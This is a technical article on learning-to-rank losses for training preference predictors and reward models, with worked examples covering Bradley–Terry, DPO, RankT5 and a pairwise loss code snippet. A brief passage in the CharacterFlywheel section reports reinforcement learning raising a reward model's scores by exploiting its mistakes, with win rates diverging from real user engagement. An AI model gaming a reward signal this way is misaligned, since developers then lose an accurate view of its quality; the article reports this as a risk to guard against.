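# Learning-to-rank losses for predicting preferences between language model outputs

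## Preference prediction as a ranking problem

Preference prediction is the task of estimating how likely a judge is to prefer each of several completions, which are texts a language model produced in answer to the same prompt. The judge is usually a person but can be another language model. Developers train preference predictors on past judgments by minimizing a loss function, which measures how far the predictions are from the judges' choices. Many of these loss functions come from learning to rank, a branch of machine learning that engineers developed for search engines in the 2000s.

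Suppose a prompt asks why the sky is blue, in words for a ten-year-old, and a language model has written four completions. Completion A is clear and correct. B is correct but rambling, C is short and vague, and D blames reflections from the sea. A predictor gives each of them a score, a single real number that is higher for a better completion: 2.0 for A, 1.0 for B, 0.5 for C and −0.5 for D. Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, describe a simple way to obtain such a number. A pretrained language model processes the prompt and the completion as one sequence, and a linear layer maps the vector at the last position to a single value. (Other designs read the score from a logit, the model's raw output for one token.)

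Judges rarely supply scores of this kind. Most often, they see two completions and pick the better one. A judge who cannot choose between them may record a tie, which some developers count as half a win for each side. A judge who sees all four completions may pick only the best one or rank them all. A full ranking gives the preferred completion in all six pairs, while a best-of-four choice gives it only in the three pairs that contain the winner. Longer lists also yield more comparisons per reading of the prompt, as Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024) point out in *LiPO*.

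The best-known use of a preference predictor is as a reward model in reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the process. Labelers compare pairs of completions, a reward model is trained on the comparisons, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its completions get higher scores. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point, partly because the reward model is accurate only on text like its training data. A simpler use is to sample several completions and keep the one with the highest score. This requires only the order of the scores, whereas reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart they are.

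### The correspondence with search

A preference predictor orders completions for a prompt, as a search engine orders documents for a query. Liu and colleagues make this mapping explicit, treating the prompt as the query and the completions as the documents, and most of the mathematics of ranking then applies unchanged.

Burges, Shaked and colleagues (2005) brought the pairwise logistic loss to search with RankNet, a neural network they built at Microsoft and described in *Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent*. Their data had 17,004 queries with up to 1,000 documents each, and human raters had graded some of the documents from 1 to 5. Earlier methods tried to predict each document's grade. Burges and colleagues considered this unnecessarily hard, since a user sees only the order of the documents, so they trained on pairs. Both documents in a pair came from the same query, just as completions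 are compared only when they answer the same prompt.

The softmax listwise loss came two years later with ListNet. In *Learning to Rank*, Cao, Qin and colleagues (2007) objected that training on pairs ignores that ranking is a prediction about a whole list. ListNet starts from a probability for every possible ordering of the list, which is workable for four items (24 orderings) but impractical for long lists (ten items already have 3.6 million). The practical form keeps only each item's probability of coming first. Bruch, Wang and colleagues (2019) study this form in *An Analysis of the Softmax Cross Entropy Loss*.

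Preference data differ from search data in two ways that don't affect the formulas. The lists are short, often just two completions, and the model takes the text itself as input, whereas RankNet used 569 precomputed features such as word counts.

### From scores to probabilities

The standard bridge from scores to probabilities is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. Write $s_A$ for the score of A, and $A \succ B$ for "the judge prefers A to B". The model assumes

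$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_A} + e^{s_B}}.$$

The right-hand side is a softmax over two items. A softmax takes the exponential of every score, which makes all of them positive, and divides each by the total, so that the results sum to one. Dividing the numerator and the denominator by $e^{s_A}$ gives the same probability in another form:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}} = \sigma(s_A - s_B).$$

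Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and passes through 0.5 at zero. Its argument, the score of A minus the score of B, is the margin. So the logistic function of a margin and the two-item softmax are one formula, and the four scores yield these predictions:

| Pair | Margin | Probability that the judge prefers the first |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.0 | 0.731 |
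| A and C | 1.5 | 0.818 |
| A and D | 2.5 | 0.924 |
| B and C | 0.5 | 0.622 |
| B and D | 1.5 | 0.818 |
| C and D | 1.0 | 0.731 |

Chess players know the same model as the Elo rating system, where a margin of 1.0 corresponds to about 174 rating points.

The assumption is strong because it requires odds to multiply along a chain. If A beats B at 2.72 to 1 and B beats C at 1.65 to 1, then A must beat C at 4.48 to 1, which is the probability of 0.818 in the table. Real judges' preferences may not follow this rule. If they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, all equally often, no set of scores can reproduce the pattern, and the best fit is three equal scores. Finite scores also cannot express certainty, because a probability of exactly 1 needs an infinite margin.

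The formula uses only margins, so adding the same constant to every score for a prompt changes no prediction. If all four scores rise by 10, to 12.0, 11.0, 10.5 and 9.5, every margin in the table stays the same. The same holds for a softmax over the whole list, since $e^{s+c} = e^c e^s$ and the factor $e^c$ cancels from the numerator and denominator. Rafailov and colleagues state as a lemma that two reward functions whose difference depends only on the prompt imply the same preference probabilities.

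A model trained only on comparisons within prompts therefore has no fixed zero, so a completion that scores 2.0 for one prompt is not necessarily better than one that scores 1.0 for another. Developers who want a stable level have to set it themselves. Some shift the scores so that they average zero, and Xiao and Zhu describe an extra training term based on the squared sum of a pair's two scores. Unlike shifting the scores, doubling them all changes the predicted probabilities. The order stays the same, but the margin between A and B rises to 2.0 and the probability to 0.881.

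### Three families of loss

*Learning to Rank for Information Retrieval* (Liu, 2009) sorts ranking methods into pointwise, pairwise and listwise approaches, and people who train reward models use the same names.

A pointwise loss takes one completion at a time and measures the distance between its score and a target for that completion alone. With a human rating $y$ as the target, the usual choice is the squared error:

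$$L_{\text{point}} = (y - s)^2.$$

The pointwise squared-error loss changes when a constant is added to every predicted score. Liu gives an example of four documents with true grades 4, 3, 2 and 1, for which a model predicts 3, 2, 1 and 0. The ranking is perfect, but the squared error is 1 for each document. This matters for preference data because raters differ in strictness. One rater may give a 4 where another gives a 3, and a pointwise model has to fit both. Xiao and Zhu still consider the pointwise approach useful when ratings are plentiful and consistent.

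A pairwise loss depends on two scores through their margin. The pairwise logistic loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley–Terry model gave to the observed winner $w$ over the loser $l$:

$$L_{\text{pair}} = -\log \sigma(s_w - s_l) = \log\left(1 + e^{-(s_w - s_l)}\right).$$

If the judge picks A over B, the loss is −log 0.731, or 0.313, using natural logarithms. If the judge picks B, it is −log 0.269, or 1.313. Training corrects each score by an amount equal to the probability the model gave to the outcome that did not occur, so the correction is 0.731 if the judge picks B and 0.269 if the judge picks A. For badly wrong pairs, the loss grows only in proportion to the margin. Burges and colleagues expected this to make the loss more robust to noisy labels than a squared loss. That expectation is also reasonable for human preferences, since some labels are mistakes.

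A listwise loss involves all the scores for a prompt at once. The softmax listwise loss needs a target distribution, a set of probabilities $t_i$ that sum to one and come from the label, and it measures the cross-entropy between that target and the softmax of the scores:

$$L_{\text{list}} = -\sum_i t_i \log \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

For the four completions, the softmax gives 0.598, 0.220, 0.133 and 0.049. If the judge picked A as the best of the four, the target is 1 for A and 0 for the others, and the loss reduces to −log 0.598, or 0.515. With only two completions and one winner, the loss becomes the pairwise logistic loss, because a two-item softmax is a logistic function of the score difference. For full rankings, the Plackett–Luce model treats the ranking as a series of softmax choices, first the best of four, then the best of the remaining three, and so on.

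### What the model reads and what the loss compares

The names of the three families describe the loss and don't specify how many completions the model reads at once. Much confusion comes from treating the two as the same.

RankNet's loss compares two scores, but the network scores one document at a time. Burges and colleagues chose this design because a model that evaluated pairs would be too slow for many applications. ListNet also scores documents one at a time and combines the scores only in the loss. Bruch and colleagues note that, with few exceptions, learning-to-rank methods score each document separately, but Liu warns against concluding from this that they are all pointwise methods. Reward models are trained on pairs of completions, but they also score each completion separately.

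A pointwise scorer reads one completion and returns its score, regardless of the loss used to train it. A joint pair model reads two completions together and returns the probability that the judge prefers the first. The phrase "pairwise reward model" could mean either a pointwise scorer trained with a pairwise loss or a joint pair model.

A pointwise scorer needs four passes to rank four completions and eight to rank eight. A joint pair model needs six and 28, or twice as many if the developer runs each pair in both orders to cancel a preference for the first position. However, the joint model can compare two texts directly and detect that they disagree about a fact. It also does not rely on the Bradley–Terry assumption, so it can represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Such a cycle does not give a ranking, and finding the order that best agrees with a full set of pairwise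 verdicts is computationally intractable in general, so developers use approximations. Liu and colleagues, for instance, average each completion's probabilities of winning.

### A score from the language model's own probabilities

The scores so far come from a separate predictor. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, trains the language model itself on preference labels and defines a score from the probabilities it gives to whole texts. For a prompt $x$ and a completion $y$,

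$$s(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, usually a copy from before preference training, and β is a positive constant that the developer sets.

The formula comes from the reinforcement learning problem that reward models serve, which is to raise the expected reward while paying a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the reference model. That problem has an exact solution. The best language model multiplies the reference probability of each completion by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the reward, and divides by a normalizing sum $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

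$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The sum $Z(x)$ runs over every possible completion and takes a lot of computation to estimate. But it depends only on the prompt, so it adds the same constant to the scores of A, B, C and D and doesn't change any preference probability. Developers can therefore leave it out and use the log ratio as the score in the pairwise logistic loss. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that, under mild assumptions, for any reward function there is a language model whose log-ratio score gives the same preference probabilities.

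With β at 0.05, the value that Liu and colleagues use, a score of 2.0 for completion A means a log ratio of 40, so the trained model gives A about $2 \times 10^{17}$ times the reference probability. Over a text of 200 tokens, this is an average factor of only 1.22 per token. A high score means that the completion has become more likely than it was under the reference model, not that it is likely overall. At the start of training the two models are usually identical, so every score is zero and the predicted preference probability for every pair is 0.5.

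### Accuracy and log loss

Two measures are enough to compare most preference predictors. Accuracy is the share of labeled pairs in which the judge preferred the completion with the higher score. Log loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the predictor assigned to the judge's choice. Guessing 0.5 every time gives an accuracy of 50% and a log loss of 0.693.

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while log loss also depends on how well calibrated the predicted probabilities are. Suppose a judge ranks the four completions in the order A, C, B, D. The predictor gets five of the six pairs right and B against C wrong, for an accuracy of 83% and a log loss of 0.347 over the six pairs. Multiplying all four scores by ten leaves the order and the accuracy unchanged, but the predictor now wrongly gives B a 0.993 probability of beating C, and the log loss rises to 0.834,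 which is worse than guessing.

Disagreement among judges limits both accuracy and log loss. If 73.1% of judges prefer A to B, a predictor with exactly the right probability is still wrong about 26.9% of them, and its log loss on that pair averages 0.582. An accuracy in the seventies on human labels may therefore reflect a weak model or divided judges, and we can't tell which from the accuracy alone. Artificial labels don't have this disagreement. When Burges and colleagues generated relevance grades with a random neural network, a two-layer RankNet trained on 12,500 examples reached 97.7% pairwise accuracy and a linear one reached 90.1%. When the grades came from a random polynomial, both stayed near 69%, even without human noise in the labels.

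Search researchers more often report measures that give extra weight to the top of the list, such as the reciprocal of the first relevant document's rank. These measures are not very informative for a single pair. Accuracy remains the usual measure for pairs, sometimes even when the predicted probabilities matter. For example, Liu and colleagues chose the version of their pairwise reward model with the highest validation accuracy, then used its win probabilities as training labels. Log loss seems like a better criterion for that purpose.

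## RankT5: a score for a whole text from one token's logit

After reading a text, a language model outputs tens of thousands of logits, one for each possible next token in its vocabulary, but a ranking loss needs one number for the whole text. The model could write a grade, but *When Should Queries Be Decomposed?* (2026) reports that ranking documents by a language model's written relevance grades, from 0 to 10, gave a worse order than the original search results. Ranking them by a score computed from the logits of "yes" and "no" gave a better one. Part of the difference may come from the model, since the logit scores came from Qwen3-Reranker, which its developers trained to answer yes or no. With any model, though, this scale allows only eleven grades, and choosing a token is a discrete step, so a ranking loss can't adjust the grade gradually.

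In October 2022, *RankT5*, a paper from Google by Zhuang, Qin and colleagues, solved this problem for search by applying the ranking loss directly to a number inside the model. The method builds on T5, a Google language model with an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output.

### monoT5: "true" against "false"

The starting point was monoT5, which Nogueira, Jiang and Lin (2020), in *Document Ranking with a Pretrained Sequence-to-Sequence Model*, built from the same language model. They gave T5 a query and a document, followed by the word "Relevant:", and trained it to write "true" for a relevant document and "false" for any other. When monoT5 ranks documents, it only needs the logits for the first output token. The score is a softmax over two of them:

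$$s = \frac{e^{z_{\text{true}}}}{e^{z_{\text{true}}} + e^{z_{\text{false}}}} = \sigma(z_{\text{true}} - z_{\text{false}}).$$

If the logit of "true" is 2.0 and the logit of "false" is −1.0, the score is σ(3.0), or 0.953. monoT5 trains by ordinary text generation on one document at a time, so its loss is pointwise.

This design reuses what the model has already learned about the words "true" and "false", which helps when labels are scarce. Nogueira and colleagues measured this with mean reciprocal rank (MRR@10). Each query scores one divided by the rank of the first relevant document, or zero if the top ten contain none, and the scores are averaged. With 2,000 training examples, a small T5 reached 0.238. BERT, an encoder whose output layer starts from random numbers, reached 0.127, below the 0.184 of plain keyword search.

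The researchers then changed the target words. After training on 2,000 examples, the score fell to 0.202 with "hot" for relevant and "orange" for irrelevant, and to 0.163 with two meaningless word fragments. After training on the full set, the choice hardly mattered, with scores of 0.355 for "true" and "false", 0.351 for "hot" and "orange", and 0.348 for the fragments.

### Why the logit of "true" fails on its own

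Nogueira and colleagues tried the simpler method of ranking by the logit of "true" and ignoring "false", and got results close to zero, about as bad as a random order. They were reordering 1,000 documents per query, usually with one relevant document among them, so a random order would give an MRR@10 of about 0.003.

The reason lies in the loss. Text-generation training applies a softmax across the vocabulary for one document at a time, and a softmax doesn't change when every logit rises by the same amount. Training therefore fixes the gap between "true" and "false" but leaves their common level free, and that level can differ from one document to the next. Here is a made-up case, which ignores all other tokens:

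| | Relevant document | Irrelevant document |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of "true" | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Logit of "false" | −1.0 | 8.0 |
| Probability of "true" | 0.953 | 0.047 |
| Generation loss | 0.049 | 0.049 |

The model classifies both documents correctly and the loss is small. But the irrelevant document has the higher "true" logit, so ranking by that logit puts it first. Zhuang and colleagues point out that using the "true" logit alone would have worked if monoT5's training had held the "false" logit at zero and excluded all other tokens, because training would then have constrained the "true" logit itself and not only its difference from the "false" logit.

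Nogueira and colleagues also got results near zero when they scored texts by the probability of "true" in a softmax over the whole vocabulary. An arbitrary constant added to every logit can't explain that failure, since it cancels in this softmax too.

### RankT5's two designs

The first RankT5 design keeps T5's encoder and decoder but drops the final softmax over the vocabulary. It uses the raw logit of one token as the document's score. This token is a placeholder from T5's vocabulary that has no meaning in ordinary text. During training, the model scores every document in a list, and the ranking loss compares the scores.

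RankT5's softmax listwise loss compares one token's logit across documents, whereas monoT5's loss compares the logits of different tokens for one document. The level of the logit now matters, because raising it for one document raises that document's score relative to the others. In the example above, a pairwise logistic loss on the two "true" logits would be 3.049, and training would raise the relevant document's logit and lower the other's. The loss doesn't use the logits of any other tokens.

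If this explanation is right, any token's logit should work as the score, including that of "true". Zhuang and colleagues tested this on MS MARCO, a collection of web search queries. Two different placeholder tokens gave an MRR@10 of 0.4277 and 0.4272. The raw logit of "true" gave 0.4230, or 0.4279 when the input also ended with monoT5's "Relevant:". So the logit of "true", which had been useless after generation training, worked about as well as the others after training with a ranking loss.

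The second design removes the decoder. The encoder produces one vector for each input token, and a pooling step either takes the first vector or averages them all. A linear layer then turns the result into a score. The two kinds of pooling performed about equally well (0.4305 and 0.4308).

### The scalar head in today's reward models

The two designs are closer than they look. A token's logit is the dot product of the model's last hidden vector with that token's row in a large output matrix. A linear layer with a single output does the same calculation with a single row:

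$$s = w^\top h + b.$$

Tools for language models expect an output matrix with a row for every token, but a reward model's head has only one row. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the internals of reward models, has to handle this difference. The main practical difference between using a token's logit and adding a new head is that the token's weights $w$ come from pretraining, while the new head's weights usually start as random numbers.

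Most current reward models use a new head at the last position. Xiao and Zhu describe this design, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls it the default. *CRISP* (2026), for example, adds a randomly initialized head to Qwen3 language models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters and trains the whole network with the pairwise logistic loss. The head is on the last token because these models process text from left to right, so only that position has access to the entire completion. T5's encoder processes text in both directions, so RankT5 can use the first position.

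The monoT5 results suggest that a randomly initialized head hurts performance most when there are few labels. Zhuang and colleagues had hundreds of thousands of labeled queries, and they leave open whether their two designs would differ with less data.

### Four losses on the same search data

For the main experiment, Zhuang and colleagues trained the large version of T5 on MS MARCO, which has about 530,000 training queries, and on Natural Questions, which has more than 50,000. A faster model first retrieved 1,000 candidate passages for each query. Each training list contained one relevant passage and up to 35 others, drawn at random from the candidates. In testing, T5 reordered all 1,000 candidates.

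They compared four losses. The pointwise loss treats each passage as a yes-or-no question and equals −log σ(*s*) for a relevant passage and −log(1 − σ(*s*)) for any other. The pairwise logistic loss and the softmax listwise loss are the ones from RankNet and ListNet. The fourth, Poly1, adds 1 − *p* to the softmax loss, where *p* is the softmax probability of the relevant passage. The table gives MRR@10 for each combination:

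| Loss | MS MARCO, encoder–decoder | MS MARCO, encoder only | Natural Questions, encoder–decoder | Natural Questions, encoder only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| monoT5 (text generation) | 0.4156 | – | 0.5406 | – |
| Pointwise | 0.4209 | 0.4216 | 0.5403 | 0.5441 |
| Pairwise logistic | 0.4177 | 0.4206 | 0.5574 | 0.5595 |
| Softmax | 0.4278 | 0.4305 | 0.5687 | 0.5620 |
| Poly1 | 0.4343 | 0.4296 | 0.5647 | 0.5689 |

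With the pointwise loss, RankT5 performs about as well as monoT5. Zhuang and colleagues expected this, because both are then yes-or-no classifiers. Most of RankT5's gain comes from the losses that the new score makes possible, rather than from the score itself.

Softmax beats the pointwise loss in all four columns, but the gap on MS MARCO is small. For the encoder–decoder it is 0.0069, the same as moving the relevant passage from second to first place for 1.4% of queries. On Natural Questions the gap is four times as large. The pairwise loss is slightly worse than the pointwise loss on MS MARCO and clearly better on Natural Questions. Neither model design is better overall. The advantage of softmax over the pointwise loss stayed about the same from the base version of T5 to one with 3 billion parameters.

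### List size and unseen datasets

The softmax results depend on long lists. Zhuang and colleagues repeated the training with 5, 10, 20, 30 and 36 passages per list, and softmax needed about 20 to 30 passages to beat the pointwise loss. On Natural Questions the benefit leveled off above 30, while on MS MARCO it was still growing at 36, the most their hardware could handle.

A likely reason is that most randomly drawn passages are easy to reject. Suppose only ten of the 999 other candidates are hard to tell from the relevant one. A list of five then includes at least one of these ten about 4% of the time, and a list of 36 about 30% of the time. In a list without a hard candidate, the relevant passage soon gets nearly all the softmax probability, and the model has little left to learn from that list.

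Models trained with the softmax loss also did better on new subjects than those trained with the pointwise loss. Zhuang and colleagues took encoder-only models trained on MS MARCO and tested them on 15 other datasets without further training. They used NDCG@10, which gives credit for each relevant document in the top ten, with more credit for higher positions, and divides the total by the best possible total. The softmax model scored higher on 11 of the 15 datasets, and its average across all of them was 0.5241, against 0.5024 for the pointwise model. About a third of that gain comes from one dataset, ArguAna, where the task is to find arguments against a claim. The softmax model also showed clear gains on the three biomedical datasets, whose vocabulary differs greatly from that of ordinary web pages.

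### Later tests of the score and the loss

Rerankers built on newer language models have mostly returned to monoT5's kind of score. *System One Models Are Not Better Rerankers* (Dinzinger, Ghosh Dastidar and Granitzer, 2026) describes two leading families, Qwen3-Reranker and Prism, that both compare the probability of "yes" with that of "no". The 3-billion-parameter monoT5 still does well in the paper's tests, with an average NDCG@10 of 0.575 over ten collections, against 0.594 for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-Reranker.

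Dinzinger and colleagues trained their own rerankers on the sum of two losses: a softmax loss over one relevant passage and 15 hard alternatives, and a yes-or-no loss on each passage. The yes-or-no loss gives the scores a fixed zero point, which a softmax over the list can't provide. This matters if a developer wants to discard every passage that scores below some threshold.

Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning or Contrastive Learning?*, tested the score and the loss together, on a language model that ranks both text and images. They trained it either to answer "yes" or "no" for each document or with a softmax loss on the "yes" logit alone. They also tried each loss with randomly initialized output weights in place of the pretrained ones. The averages over 40 test sets were:

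| Loss | Pretrained token weights | New random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, one document at a time | 58.09 | 56.75 |
| Softmax over the list | 56.40 | 57.72 |

The yes-or-no loss did best with the pretrained weights, which already encode the meaning of the two words. The softmax loss benefits less from that meaning and did better with a new head. Dai and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gap to the smaller training corrections under softmax.

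Their result seems to contradict RankT5, but these lists had only one relevant document and four others, half of them random. The yes-or-no loss still did better with up to 16 irrelevant documents per list, but softmax needed 20 to 30 in RankT5.

Short lists can be enough if the alternatives are hard. *Building Better Encoder-only Cross-Encoders* (Morand, Vast and colleagues, 2026) compared six losses across nine encoders and three random seeds, for a total of 162 training runs. Softmax over one relevant passage and seven alternatives had the best average rank (1.57), and the pointwise loss had the worst (5.59). This comparison favored softmax, because its seven alternatives came from a stronger search model and were harder to reject. But when the researchers trained three of the encoders with the pointwise loss and a pairwise loss on the same alternatives, softmax still led, though the pairwise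 loss was close.

Whether the pairwise or the softmax loss works better is less settled. Seetharaman, Zamani and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Cross-Encoder Reranking*, trained encoders on lists of one relevant passage and ten others. At 1 billion parameters, the pairwise logistic loss was best, with an NDCG@10 of 0.378, about two points above softmax and four to five above the pointwise loss. So losses that compare texts have a fairly consistent advantage over the pointwise loss for encoders, but the evidence is mixed for language models that can answer "yes" or "no".

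### From documents to completions

RankT5's methods for computing a score work for completions without changes, as the scalar heads in reward models show. Its results about losses are harder to transfer because the lists are different. A prompt usually comes with two to eight completions, most of them plausible, whereas a RankT5 list has one relevant passage and up to 35 others that are mostly irrelevant. With two completions, the pairwise and softmax losses are identical.

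RankT5's list-length threshold of 20 to 30 probably doesn't apply to lists of four or eight completions. Longer lists helped RankT5 because they were more likely to include a hard competitor, but nearly every competitor is hard when the texts are completions. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) trained ten models on Anthropic's public preference data. Without extra input features, none reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.74, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They attribute this to pairs in which both responses are partly right or partly flawed.

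Hard competitors also carry a risk. When Morand and colleagues drew the seven alternatives from the top 50 search results instead of the top 500, softmax fell from the best loss to the worst. They attribute this to passages that answer the query but aren't labeled as relevant, which the loss treats as wrong. This should be less of a problem with preference data, because a judge has read the losing completions and preferred another. But if two completions are almost equally good and the judge's choice is nearly random, the softmax loss still lowers the loser's score as if it were clearly worse.

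The pointwise yes-or-no loss has a different problem with preferences. Whether a passage answers a query doesn't depend on the other passages in the list, but a completion may be preferred to one alternative and not to another, so it would count as a "yes" in one comparison and a "no" in the other. A pointwise loss therefore makes more sense when judges have rated each completion separately. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) compares the two kinds of label on HelpSteer2, which has both ratings and preferences for the same responses. Reward models trained to predict the ratings did much better than models trained with the pairwise logistic loss. However, the ratings contained more information, because the preference version leaves out pairs that the annotators couldn't tell apart.

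Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Judge Once*, come closest to testing softmax on lists of completions. They trained a reward model to score answers to questions about images and videos, using a softmax loss over all the answers to a question, with one marked as the best. They compared it with a model that scores each answer separately and is trained with the pairwise logistic loss. Averaged over six benchmarks, the softmax model scored 64.8% against 54.0% for the separate-scoring model with one base model, and 65.1% against 63.0% with another.

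On the second base model, the separate scorer scored higher on three of the four benchmarks that use pairs, while the softmax model scored higher on both that require picking the best of four answers, by 9 and 7 points. These results don't isolate the effect of the loss, because the softmax model also reads all the answers in one pass, so each answer's score can depend on the answers before it. A clean test would keep the separate scorer and change only the loss.

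## CharacterFlywheel: from single scores to pair probabilities

Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, varied the model's input while keeping the training data and the logistic loss the same. CharacterFlywheel is Meta's process for improving the language models behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Annotators compared two replies to the same conversation and picked the more engaging one. Nie and colleagues trained a pointwise scorer and a joint pair model on these choices, both starting from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1.

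### Two models trained on the same pairs

The pointwise scorer uses the pairwise logistic loss, $-\log \sigma(s(x, y_w) - s(x, y_l))$, where $x$ is the conversation and $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the preferred and rejected completions.

The joint pair model reads the conversation with both completions and returns a single logit $g$. Its loss is the usual one for a yes-or-no classifier:

$$L_{\text{joint}} = -\big[t \log \sigma(g(x, y_0, y_1)) + (1 - t) \log(1 - \sigma(g(x, y_0, y_1)))\big],$$

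where $t$ is 1 if the annotator preferred $y_0$ and 0 if the annotator preferred $y_1$. If $g$ were always the difference of two scores, the two losses would be identical. The joint pair model doesn't have that restriction, so $g$ can depend on any relation between the two texts.

Only the scorer guides reinforcement learning. For evaluation, Nie and colleagues use both models to compute win rates, the share of prompts on which a predictor prefers the new language model's reply to the old one's. A second predictor helps because reinforcement learning can raise the scorer's scores by exploiting its mistakes. But the two models probably make many of the same mistakes, because they start from the same weights and train on the same data.

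Version 12 of the language model beat its predecessor on 70.7% of prompts according to a reward model trained on user traffic, but on only 43.7% according to one trained on internal traffic. In a test with real users, engagement depth fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues now try to keep win rates below 65%. The disagreement between the two reward models was a warning sign, so comparing predictors trained on different data may be a better safeguard than comparing two designs trained on the same data.

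They also compared the two designs directly. Three annotators judged each pair in a sample of user traffic, and the researchers trained both models on three versions of the labels. They then measured accuracy on pairs with one randomly chosen label and on pairs where all three annotators agreed:

| Training labels | Scorer, one label | Joint model, one label | Scorer, unanimous | Joint model, unanimous |
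|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training on this sample | 59.0% | 59.1% | 66.8% | 67.1% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 59.0% | 60.6% | 70.9% | 72.9% |
| All three labels | 58.9% | 61.5% | 70.6% | 72.1% |
| One random label | 60.2% | 60.7% | 71.0% | 72.5% |

The joint pair model was more accurate in all six comparisons after training, by 0.5 to 2.6 points, though Nie and colleagues report no error bars. Most of the 10-point difference between the two test sets comes from disagreement among annotators, which neither design can remove.

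### The margin matrix

A pointwise scorer yields pair probabilities in four steps. Score each completion once, subtract every score from every other to get a matrix of margins, apply the logistic function to each margin, and keep only the pairs that have a label. With scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −0.5 for the four answers about the blue sky, the matrix of probabilities is:

| Probability that the judge prefers | to A | to B | to C | to D |
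|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.500 | 0.731 | 0.818 | 0.924 |
| B | 0.269 | 0.500 | 0.622 | 0.818 |
| C | 0.182 | 0.378 | 0.500 | 0.731 |
| D | 0.076 | 0.182 | 0.269 | 0.500 |

Suppose the judge picked A as the best of the four. The labeled pairs are A over B, A over C and A over D, with losses of 0.313, 0.201 and 0.079, or 0.198 on average. The other three pairs have no label, so the loss excludes them. Before averaging, training pushes A's score up with a strength of 0.269 + 0.182 + 0.076 = 0.527 and pushes B, C and D down by 0.269, 0.182 and 0.076. B gets the largest push because its score was closest to A's.

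Prompts in a batch often have different numbers of completions. The usual solution is to pad the short lists with dummy scores and exclude them through the labels:

```
# scores[b, i]   score of completion i for prompt b (padding: 0)
# won[b, i, j]   1 if the judge preferred i to j, otherwise 0

margin      = scores[:, :, None] - scores[:, None, :]
pair_loss   = log(1 + exp(-margin))            # -log sigmoid(margin)
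n_pairs     = won.sum(axis=(1, 2))             # labeled pairs per prompt
prompt_loss = (won * pair_loss).sum(axis=(1, 2)) / maximum(n_pairs, 1)
loss        = prompt_loss.sum() / count(n_pairs > 0)
```

The dummy scores should be zero and not minus infinity, because subtracting one infinity from another gives an undefined value that spreads through the sum. Each labeled pair appears once in `won`, in the winner's row. (A tie can enter as 0.5 in both directions.)

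The code averages the loss within each prompt first, then across prompts. Suppose the batch also contains a prompt with two completions, where the winner's margin is 0.5 and the loss is 0.474. Averaging within prompts first gives a batch loss of 0.336, while averaging over all four labeled pairs gives 0.267. Averaging over all pairs would give a prompt with a full ranking of eight completions 28 times the weight of a prompt with two.

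### The cost of reading completions together

A scorer needs $K$ passes for $K$ completions, while a joint pair model that reads every pair in both orders needs $K(K-1)$. Each joint pass is also longer because it contains two completions. With a 500-token conversation and eight completions of 200 tokens each, the scorer processes 5,600 tokens and the joint model processes 50,400, nine times as many.

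The difference in computation is much smaller in training, because a joint pair model only has to read the labeled pairs. Choosing the best of four answers takes four passes with a scorer and three longer passes with a joint pair model. The extra computation therefore matters mainly when the model is in use. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, mention systems that sample many answers to a reasoning problem and use a ranking model to choose one.

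### What scores guarantee and what they rule out

Converting scores to pair probabilities guarantees two kinds of consistency. First, the probabilities of A over B and B over A sum to 1, because swapping the two completions changes the sign of the margin and σ(−*m*) = 1 − σ(*m*). If the probability is 0.731 for A over B, it is 0.269 for B over A. Second, the preferences can't form a cycle, because if A scores higher than B and B higher than C, then A scores higher than C.

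Real judges can produce cycles even when each of them is consistent. Suppose one judge ranks three completions A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and another C, A, B. Two of the three judges prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The odds are 2 to 1 in each pair, so a perfect fit would need

$$s_A - s_B = \log 2, \qquad s_B - s_C = \log 2, \qquad s_C - s_A = \log 2.$$

The left-hand sides add up to zero and the right-hand sides to 3 log 2, or about 2.08, so no scores satisfy all three equations. The best fit sets the three scores equal and has a log loss of 0.693, compared with 0.637 for a model that predicted two thirds for each pair.

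Xing (2026) proves the general rule in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*. When the comparisons connect all the completions and no probability is 0 or 1, scores can fit the pair probabilities exactly if and only if the log odds add up to zero around every loop of comparisons. So even preferences without a cycle can't be fitted exactly if, for example, the odds of A over C don't equal the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C.

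To see how much this matters in practice, Xing analyzed votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two anonymous language models. Removing ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the variation in log odds, measured by weighted squares, compared with the 2.5% that sampling noise alone would produce on average (p = 0.008).

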